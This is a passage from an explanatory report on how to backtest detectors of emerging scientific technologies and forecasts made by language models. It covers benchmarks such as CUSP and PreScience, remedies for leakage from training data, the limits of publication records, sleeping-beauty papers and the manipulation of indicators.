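Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a much larger benchmark called CUSP. It covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, drawn from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, lists of popular AI papers, and records of AI test scores. From these, they made 17,429 questions of four kinds:

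- whether a stated advance will happen by a given date
- which of four approaches will achieve it
- how the model itself would solve the problem
- in which month the result will appear

One event is an opioid study, published in December 2025, which found that drugs favouring one step in a receptor's cycle strengthened pain relief in mice without worsening the effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 answered that this would not happen by then, chose the wrong mechanism and predicted it for November 2029.

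The table gives results for events after each model's training cutoff.

| Model | Training cutoff | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Own solution (out of 10) | Median date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 5.0 | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 4.0 | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 4.2 | 10 months late |
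| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% | 46.6% | 3.9 | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 3.5 | 4 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 51.9% | 53.0% | 3.3 | 26 months late |

On the yes/no questions, every model did worse than always answering "no", which scores 57%. The multiple-choice scores were far above the 25% expected from guessing. The models seem able to select a sensible approach from a list, but not to predict whether a particular result will arrive. All six are older than the leading models of late 2026, so the scores may not hold for current ones.

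Some of the weakness comes from the questions. The false statements are altered versions of real findings, so the answer to a yes/no question often depends on a detail, such as whether a drug prolongs pain relief or leaves it unchanged. Detecting that a topic is growing does not require predicting such details.

The late dates are partly a result of selection, because CUSP includes an advance only if it had happened by March 2026. Suppose an advance was equally likely to arrive in 2025 or 2029. A forecast of 2027 would be right on average, but CUSP would include the advance only if it arrived in 2025, and the forecast would then count as two years late. Wu and colleagues also compare the models with a rule that always guesses the average date of the events. The rule scores 0.58 to 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the models score 0.18 to 0.50. Nobody could have used the rule at the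 time, because the average date was not yet known.

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence on 100 AI events. The people got 73% of the yes/no questions and 67% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 52.5% and 40% for GPT-4o. However, many of the events had already happened when the people answered. They could skip events they recognised, but unlike GPT-4o they knew roughly how AI had developed since 2023, so their scores are also subject to leakage.

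Another experiment shows how much a real leak can raise a score. On events after GPT-5.4's cutoff, giving the model web search limited to earlier information raised its date score by 0.07. Removing the limit raised the score by a further 0.44, because the model could then look up the answer.

### Forecasting topics and new combinations

CUSP's questions are about single events. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a task closer to technology detection. It uses 97,820 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025, sorted into 202 topics. The task is to predict how each topic's share of papers changes from the first year to the second.

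The methods tested on this task were all simple. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line explained 15% of the variation between topics. The best method, based on the citation records of each topic's authors, explained 17%. A third method, based on how often other papers cited the topic's papers, had the highest correlation with the actual changes (0.61), but it got their size so wrong that predicting the same change for every topic would have been more accurate. It could still help a detector that only ranks topics.

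Ajith and colleagues used language models to predict the content of individual papers. Each model received the main works that a future paper would cite and had to write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 scored 5.6 out of 10 for similarity to the real paper, while a randomly chosen cited work scored 4.3. The list of cited works is information from the future, because choosing what to combine is a large part of having an idea. Three of the models had training cutoffs after the test period began, so their training data could have included some of the test papers, but they scored no higher than GPT-5. Ajith and colleagues also checked the effect of this overlap separately and found that it was small.

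They then had the system write a year of simulated papers, adding each day's output to the literature available for the next. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and grew more alike, so such a simulation is likely to miss unusual emerging topics.

*Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) uses a neural network rather than a language model. Gu and Krenn linked 37,960 concepts in optics and quantum physics through 21 million papers, then trained the network on 141 measures of each pair of concepts, such as how many neighbours they share. The network predicted which pairs not yet combined in any paper would collect at least 100 citations within three years. It was trained on data from 2016–2019, and its forecasts from 2019 were scored against data from 2022. It ranked a successful pair above an unsuccessful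 one 94.8% of the time.

That figure falls to about 67% when the test includes only pairs that researchers later combined, and the network has to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with at most five. The network is therefore much better at predicting which ideas researchers will combine than which combinations will be highly cited.

Success is also so rare that a detector can get a high ranking score and still have low precision. In a version of the test that defined success as at least ten citations, one setting caught 83% of the successful pairs and flagged 10% of the others. The average pair received 0.029 citations, so at most 0.29% of pairs can have reached ten, and precision at that setting was at most 2.4%. The pairs at the very top of the list, however, received over a thousand times the average number of citations.

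The network itself contains no information from later text, but Gu and Krenn drew its concept list from papers up to February 2023. The 2019 network therefore includes concepts that were still obscure or had not yet appeared. The Science4Cast competition had the same weakness.

### Remedies for model memory

#### Telling the model to ignore what came later

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use only knowledge from before the forecast date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest after every cutoff. The instruction closed 48% of the accuracy gap between the two groups, ranging from 33% on politics questions to 91% on business questions. Knowledge of heavily reported events seems hardest to suppress,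 so the instruction may work poorly in backtests on famous technologies.

Reading the model's reasoning does not reveal the problem. In an audit, more than 98% of the written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet the gap remained. The gap was larger in models trained to reason at length, although their reasoning seemed to contain slightly fewer such references.

The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included text from that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data did not. Their errors were similar on questions that neither could have seen. This pattern makes leakage likely, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also had more recent background knowledge, which is a legitimate advantage. The instruction may therefore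 work somewhat better than the 48% indicates, though not well enough for a backtest.

#### Filtering what the model can retrieve

Date filters on web search often let through later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran searches for 393 resolved forecasting questions, limiting Google to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

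Some site owners had updated old pages, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Other pages had links to new articles beside the old text, or carried the wrong date. Omissions can also reveal information. A timeline of US relations with Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that none had started by then.

El Lahib and colleagues then took 93 questions for which at least one page had revealed the answer, and gave a model different sets of pages for them. The model's average squared error was 0.11 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with clean pages or no pages. Because they chose questions with severe leaks, the difference shows how much a leak can distort the error when it occurs, not the average effect.

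Searching a publication database is less likely to expose the model to later information than searching the open web, because most papers change little after they appear. The tester should still freeze the search rankings along with the records, since a present-day ranking favours work that became important. Filtering the search results also does not remove what the model learned in training.

#### Hiding names

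Testers in finance sometimes replace company names and dates with neutral labels so that the model cannot recognise the case. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that this masking did not stop models from recalling past economic figures. Masking is even less promising for technologies, because an abstract about a bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA at a chosen site describes CRISPR gene editing whether or not it uses the name. Removing enough detail to hide the subject would also remove what a detector needs to judge it. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) examines this loss of information using transcripts of company calls from after the models' training cutoff, so memory cannot affect the result.

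#### Models trained only on earlier text

The most thorough remedy is a model whose training text stops at the forecast date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including TiMaGPT, which has twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, which have yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) adds twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. These cutoffs suit technology backtests well, but the models are tiny by current standards, so a poor result may only show that the model cannot understand a scientific abstract.

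Larger models exist with much earlier training cutoffs. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with 7.2 billion parameters on text up to 1913. In their test of historical events, talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and the 1913 model at most 6.2%. *Chronologic* (2026) found a similar weakness, with talkie scoring about 23% on knowledge of past periods and two large modern models scoring 94% and 98%.

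Even these models pick up a little information from after their cutoff dates. Luo and colleagues' model produced answers about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to journals founded before 1913. The library's records had dated every later volume of these journals to the year the series began. Talkie could name the US president of 1936. Training a model to follow instructions can also introduce later information if a modern model writes or grades the examples. Luo and colleagues therefore took all the answers from old documents and limited the vocabulary to words in the source and a few common ones.

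For now, date-limited models are more useful for measuring leakage than for detecting technologies. *DatedGPT* compares forecasts of share returns with and without later training text. Leakage from that text added 0.26 percentage points of return per standard deviation of the signal. On its *talkie 13b* page, talkie-lm offers a modern model of the same design and training effort for such comparisons.

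#### Outcomes from after training

The tester can also use an ordinary model and test it only on outcomes that postdate its training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated training cutoff, and therefore recommends the release date as a strict limit, provided that nobody has updated the model since.

This remedy takes time. With a horizon of three or four years, a model released in 2026 cannot have a full score until about 2030, when few people will still use it. It is more practical to test an older model, such as one released in early 2023, which can forecast from that date and be scored on publication records from 2026 once the database has caught up. The result applies to a weak model, but that model cannot have memorized the outcomes.

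*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids a long wait for outcomes by asking models to predict economic figures shortly before their release. CUSP also has a set of open questions. For one, Wu and colleagues asked when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI systems that operate computers, would reach 83%. The best score was 79.6% in April 2026 and reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted. Short-term questions like these can be scored quickly, but they test a different skill from spotting a topic years before it grows.

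#### Measuring the leak

Many testers look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Wu and colleagues found only modest differences in CUSP. GPT-5.4, for example, did 3.8 points better on multiple-choice questions about events before its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that this comparison cannot determine whether leakage occurred, because models also have more legitimate knowledge about the period near their cutoff. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after training, so none could have seen an answer. Four still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in squared error.

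To separate leakage from the benefit of fresh background knowledge, the tester needs evidence from outside the backtest. One option is to look for a sudden drop in performance at the model's training cutoff, since the benefit of background knowledge should fade gradually. On dated programming problems, Zhang and Stadie found drops of 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff. This test suits events with a clear date better than a topic that grows over three years, because hints of the topic's growth appear throughout that period and the effect of leakage would also fade gradually.

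The other option is a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes:

leak = (tested model's early score − its late score) − (second model's early score − its late score)

Here the early score covers outcomes from before the tested model's cutoff, the late score covers outcomes from after it, and higher scores are better. If the tested model's precision falls from 40% to 25% and the second model's falls from 30% to 24%, the estimated leak is 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points, and the corrected early precision is 40 − 9 = 31%. This estimate requires that both models benefit equally from recent background knowledge. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second model, they estimated a leak that a comparison with a better-matched model did not confirm.

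## What publication records cannot show about later impact

Most users care about publication growth only as a sign of something else, such as a treatment that works or a product that sells. Three links connect a detector's flag to wide use, and each can fail.

1. **From signal to papers:** the flagged topic attracts more publications.
2. **From papers to a working technology:** somebody turns the research into something that does its job reliably.
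3. **From a working technology to wide use:** people outside the laboratory adopt it.

Suppose a detector flags 100 topics and publications grow in 40 of them. If a fifth of those 40 topics lead to a working technology, eight remain, and if a quarter of those eight technologies spread widely, two remain. A backtest on publication growth would give a precision of 40%. The precision for wide use would be only 2%, or higher if any of the 60 topics that didn't grow also led to widely used technologies.

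### From signal to papers

There is good evidence that flagged topics are more likely than others to grow exceptionally. In the 2014 test by Klavans and colleagues, about 35% of flagged topics did so, compared with 4% of all topics, though accuracy varied widely between fields.

Most published backtests measure the outcome by counting later papers, uses of a term or citations, so the signal and the outcome come from the same literature. A few use an outcome closer to a working technology. Hutchins and colleagues, for example, used citation by a clinical trial or guideline. None of the main tests measures whether what it flagged came into wide use.

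*Impact of medical technologies may be predicted using constructed graph bibliometrics* (Jiang, Raza and colleagues, 2024) applied DELPHI's method to 1,485,958 papers from 40 medical journals, giving a machine-learning model the same 28 features that Weis and Jacobson had used. The study defined impact as ranking in the top 5% of papers by position in the citation network, usually five years after publication. This is narrower than the title may suggest, since the measure includes no data on patients, products or treatments.

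The reported accuracy is also much too high. Using only data from the year of publication, the model correctly classified 98% of high-impact papers and 93% of the others. But Jiang and colleagues balanced the two groups with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending similar real ones, before they split the data into training and test sets. An artificial paper in the test set could therefore be a blend of papers that the model had trained on. If 5% of the real papers were high-impact, about 95% of the high-impact papers in the balanced data were artificial.

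Balancing also hides the base rate. The model wrongly flagged 6.65% of ordinary papers, which hardly matters when they make up half of the test set. With the real base rate of 5%, precision would be:

(0.05 × 0.978) ÷ (0.05 × 0.978 + 0.95 × 0.0665) = 44%

This is a best case because it assumes the model would do as well on real papers as on artificial ones. Jiang and colleagues call for tests on future papers, which would show whether it does.

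### From papers to a working technology

Polywater and cold fusion show that a topic can attract hundreds of papers without producing anything that works. Sound research can also take a long time to produce useful results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about 80,150 AI publications in the natural sciences, and the number rises every year. But *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) found more rhetoric than results in drug development, one of the most promising applications of AI.

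That comparison is loose, since most of those papers have nothing to do with drugs. The gap may also reflect a delay rather than a failure. GeekWire's *The Virgin Unicorns* says a drug takes about a decade to develop, and a pre-clinical candidate has under a 10% chance of reaching the market. A three-year backtest ends long before anyone knows which candidates will reach it.

#### Patent text and historic inventions

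Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared a signal with inventions that mattered in practice. They analysed the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 and looked for patents that resemble later ones but not earlier ones:

importance = similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

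Kelly and colleagues count two patents as similar if they share distinctive words, and they judge which words are distinctive using only patents granted before the earlier of the two. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". The phrase counts for a lot under this method because it was rare in 1888, but it would count for little if judged against all patents up to 2010, where it is common. Any detector that weights words by rarity needs the same precaution in a backtest.

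They then took about 250 historically significant patents from online lists and looked up each one's rank, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Randomly chosen patents would average 0.5.

| Comparison | Average rank by text | Average rank by citations |
|---|---|---|
| All patents together | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| After subtracting each year's average | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Only against patents of the same year | 0.78 | 0.69 |

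Much of the advantage over citations comes from gaps in the citation data. The US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018. Citations do much better when each patent is compared with others from its own time.

The text measure also had some bad misses, ranking pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. Its precision is unknown because the list contains only successes. Kelly and colleagues call the top 10% of patents, roughly 900,000, breakthroughs, and the list contains about 250 patents.

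The measure can't give an early warning in this form, since it needs ten years of later patents. However, Kelly and colleagues found that versions based on shorter periods help to predict later citations. The measure is only weakly related to a patent's monetary value. Among patents from the same company, year and technical class, those in the top tenth of the ranking are worth only 0.23% to 0.47% more than those in the middle, as estimated from share prices. Citations are about as weakly related to value, and a patent can earn a lot by blocking competitors without being much of an advance.

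Recent language models might improve the measure. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* found that they match human judgements of patent similarity much better than older word-weighting methods such as Kelly's. But using a recent model in a backtest would bring back the later knowledge that Kelly and colleagues deliberately excluded.

### From a working technology to wide use

The best evidence on this link comes from economists who study jobs. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) traces technologies from US patents into business.

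1. They collected about three million patents by US inventors, filed from 1976 to 2014, and extracted 17 million two-word phrases.
2. They dropped phrases already in use before 1970 and kept those in heavily cited patents, which left 36,563.
3. They used Wikipedia to separate technologies, such as "fingerprint sensor", from problems and management terms.
4. They dated each technology's emergence to the first year in which it had enough patents and then grew by at least 10% a year for five years. This left 1,286 technologies.
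5. They searched for these in 321,373 earnings calls, in which company executives talk to investors, and in about 200 million online job advertisements.

About 51 million advertisements from 2010 to 2019 mention at least one of the technologies. The 276 technologies mentioned most often in earnings calls account for 77% of them.

| Earnings calls that mention it | Examples | Average patents | Average job advertisements |
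|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | Smartphone, machine learning | 7,682 | 141,634 |
| 10–99 | Pulse oximeter, liquid chromatograph | 4,287 | 26,128 |
| Under 10 | Ultrasonic horn, suction filtration | 3,005 | 1,165 |

On average, technologies in the top group have 2.6 times as many patents as those in the bottom group, but 122 times as many job advertisements. Patent counts alone would give an analyst little idea how far apart the groups are. All of these technologies had already passed a test of influence on other inventors, so the difference arises after the point where most backtests stop.

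Technologies also take far longer to come into wide use than any usual backtest horizon. Kalyani and colleagues measured how unevenly the jobs for each technology were spread over 917 US urban areas. The unevenness fell by 18.5% in the first decade after emergence, which implies more than 50 years to full dispersion. The 50-year figure is an extrapolation, because none of the technologies had emerged more than 43 years before the data end.

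The study is not a backtest, because its list of technologies depends on later citations and on Wikipedia, and nobody could have known a technology's emergence year until five years afterwards. Job advertisements miss some use of a technology, since employers stop mentioning it once everyone uses it, but they would still make a good outcome measure for a backtest. A tester could take every technical phrase in the papers of 2005, run the detector, and count the 2019 advertisements that mention each phrase, whether or not the detector flagged it.

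*A protocol for retrospective translational science case studies of health interventions* recommends adding data on disease rates, health care use and medical spending to the usual counts of papers and patents. The protocol is for case studies of known interventions, but a tester could use the same data to score flagged medical technologies on their later impact.

### Papers ignored for decades

Some important work shows no early signal. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts few citations for years and then suddenly becomes popular. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched for such papers among 22 million spanning more than a century.

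They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its peak year, then measure how far the real count falls below the line:

beauty coefficient = sum over all years up to the peak of (line − citations) ÷ (citations, or 1 if there are none)

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper that has no citations until the tenth year after publication, when it gets 20, scores 90. If the same 20 citations arrive in the fiftieth year instead, it scores 490. The table shows five of the 15 highest-scoring papers.

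| Paper | Published | Woke |
|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 |
| Wilson, on statistical inference | 1927 | 1999 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 |

Wilson's paper, the source of the Wilson interval, slept for 72 years.

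The cause of an awakening often lies in another field. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. A detector limited to a paper's home field would pick up little of this, and before researchers in the other field take an interest, there may be nothing to detect in any field.

Ke and colleagues argue that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, because beauty coefficients range continuously from ordinary papers to extreme ones. How rare sleeping beauties are depends on the cutoff. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) sets fixed limits for the sleep and the awakening, and estimates that about one in 1,000 papers with few or no citations in their first five years becomes a sleeping beauty. Flagging all such papers would therefore have a precision of about 0.1%. The beauty coefficient can't narrow the selection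 in advance, because it depends on the later citation peak.

A normal backtest doesn't count these misses as errors. With a forecast date in 1960 and a five-year horizon, it would score a method as correct for not flagging the graphite oxide paper.

However, not every sleeping beauty is a missed technology. Statisticians used Pearson's method, now called principal component analysis, long before 2002, often without citing the original paper. A detector that tracks topics can also catch a revival that a detector of individual papers would miss, because the new work forms a growing topic.

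### Predicted long before anyone could make it

According to Winnink and colleagues, Philip Wallace calculated the expected properties of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 1947. Researchers could not check these predictions on a freestanding sheet until 2004, when Konstantin Novoselov, Andre Geim and others reported one. Novoselov and Geim won the Nobel Prize in 2010.

A method that flagged graphene as an emerging technology in 1947 would have picked the right material, but its forecast would have failed over any practical time horizon. Physicists had no way to isolate a single sheet until 2004, and nobody could have predicted that date by counting theoretical papers.

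After 2004 the publication record becomes useful again. Chemists often make graphene from graphite oxide, which probably explains why citations to the 1958 paper on graphite oxide began to rise sharply in 2007. A detector could have flagged graphene around then, early enough to give a manufacturer years of warning but too late for a physicist who hoped to make the discovery.

### Work that companies do not publish

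A detector that uses publication records can't detect work that nobody publishes. Artificial intelligence research used to be unusually open, but Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading companies began asking staff to keep advances secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers, after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT.

Stanford University (2025) reported a general decline in an index of how much AI developers disclose. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but in 2025 they ranked last and second-to-last among the six companies scored every year. Meta released no technical report for its main Llama 4 model, and Google released its report on Gemini 2.5 late. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code,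 size or training data volume of several of their largest systems.

Outside scrutiny fills only part of the gap. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what independent evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

These sources describe disclosure, not the number of papers, so they can't show how much research no longer appears in the publication record. Some results also reach the public without a paper. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, in a tweet. A detector would have picked it up only once other people wrote about it.

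The problem extends beyond AI. Healthcare Dive describes a Stanford study of 47 health start-ups that had each reached a value of more than $1 billion, 22 of which had no highly cited medical papers. But a high valuation does not prove that a product works. One such start-up was Theranos, whose blood tests did not work as the company claimed. A lack of highly cited papers may therefore mean either that the detector has missed a working technology or that the technology does not work. Distinguishing between the two requires data on outcomes, such as measured performance.

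Other records can replace some of the missing papers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, for example, includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that hires dozens of people for an unfamiliar specialism reveals something about its plans. Because the archive is daily, future testers will also be able to see what was visible on each date.

### New combinations of old parts

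An innovation can also spread without a burst of new research. Publications on batteries, radio and touch screens might all grow at ordinary rates while the smartphone, which combines them, changes how people live.

Patents and business records cover such cases better than papers do. "Smart phone" is among the technologies executives mentioned most in the earnings calls that Kalyani and colleagues studied. But their method needs a recognisable name, and inventors may not settle on one until after the first products appear.

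### Gaps in language and coverage

A database can also miss published work. Three papers from *Physical Review* were among the top 15 sleeping beauties in the general database that Ke and colleagues used, but not among the top ones in a database of physics journals alone. Most of the citations that later brought them attention came from outside those journals, so a user of the physics database would have missed most of their later impact.

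Language has a similar effect. Scopus requires its journals to provide abstracts in English, so it leaves out work in journals that don't. Patent data can be just as narrow. Kalyani and colleagues included only US inventors, although residents of other countries file about half of all US patent applications. Stanford HAI reports that China now leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants. The most cited Chinese work is easy to find in English, but early work in local journals may not be.

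A tester can measure the damage by starting from outcomes outside the database, such as every new type of product sold in a given industry. For each one, the tester checks whether the database contained any relevant papers at the forecast date. This share sets an upper limit on recall:

recall = share of successes present in the database × share of those that the detector flagged

If only 28 of 40 successful products had left a trace in the publication record, a detector using that record could have a recall of at most 70%. If it flagged half of those 28, its recall would be 35%. The usual backtest would give 50%, because it draws its successes from the publication database and so leaves out the other 12 products.

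### When an indicator steers money

Past authors did not know that a detector would analyze their papers. If a funder starts to use the detector's flags, researchers will have a reason to produce whatever triggers them.

Researchers might be able to push a term above the Emergence Score's cut-off by adding it to a few abstracts, without doing any new research. Suppose a term has appeared in two papers a year for ten years, in a field with 400 papers a year. Its score is zero because its use has not changed. If researchers add the term to the abstracts of extra papers in the tenth year, each paper raises the score by 0.45. Four papers bring it to 1.8, just above the cut-off of 1.77. The term also passes the other tests as long as several groups have used it.

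Existing rewards already distort the publication record. Jiang and colleagues mention researchers who cite themselves or publish several papers on one topic to improve their citation statistics. In the IAI TV interview *John Ioannidis*, the Stanford medical researcher cites an estimate that 5.8% of biomedical papers published in 2023 were entirely fake, or some 174,000 if about three million are published a year. How much a detector's flags would add to this distortion is unknown, because the evidence concerns rewards for publishing and being cited, not for working on flagged topics.

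A backtest can't measure how people would react to a detector, because the historical records predate it, but a tester can estimate how easily the detector could be manipulated. The tester adds a few invented papers to an old record, or inserts a term into existing abstracts, and counts how many changes it takes to trigger a flag. Signals that depend on other people's behaviour, such as purchases or independent measurements, should be harder to fake than word counts.

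If a funder supports the topics a detector flags, that support will itself attract papers, and later tests will overstate the detector's accuracy. To separate the detector's accuracy from the effect of support, the funder could choose half of the flagged topics at random, keep them secret and give them no special support. The growth of these topics would show how well the detector predicts, and the difference in growth between the two halves would show how much the attention and money added.

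### Directing experts' attention

Developers often reply that a detector only has to help experts decide where to look, not predict impact. Winnink and colleagues take this position. Their algorithms narrow the search, and specialists decide which flagged papers are breakthroughs.

In one backtest, the algorithms excluded more than 99% of the papers in the database and still identified founding work for most of the Nobel Prizes in the test. False alarms do little harm if an expert reviews the remaining papers, because the expert may know things that are not in the publication record, such as whether a material is too toxic to sell or a rival company has already solved the problem.

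But experts can't correct for topics that never reach them. A list may make such misses more likely if it replaces the conversations and conference visits through which experts would have found those topics. A list of topics they already know has no value, however accurate it is. The exercise by Probasco and Schoeberl shows that experts can find something new with a list, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have found more by spending the same hours on ordinary reading.

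The claim about attention therefore needs a test of experts with and without the detector. A tester could assign analysts at random to three groups:

- The first group receives the detector's list.
- The second receives a list of the same length from a simple growth rule.
- The third receives no list.

Everyone gets the same number of hours and names the ten topics that most deserve support. The tester later scores these choices on an outcome outside the literature, without knowing which group made them.

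A test of whether a detector's list helps analysts choose successful topics has to run forward in time, because experts remember how well-known technologies in old data turned out. The test also has to be large. Suppose 10% of the topics chosen without the list later succeed, compared with 15% of those chosen with it. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the test would need about 680 choices in each group, or 68 analysts per group naming ten topics each. It would need more if analysts tend to choose the same topics. No trial of this kind appears to be public.

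A smaller study could measure a quicker outcome, such as how many topics each analyst found that were new to them and that they still thought worth following a year later. That would test whether the list changes what experts pay attention to, but not whether they end up backing better technologies.
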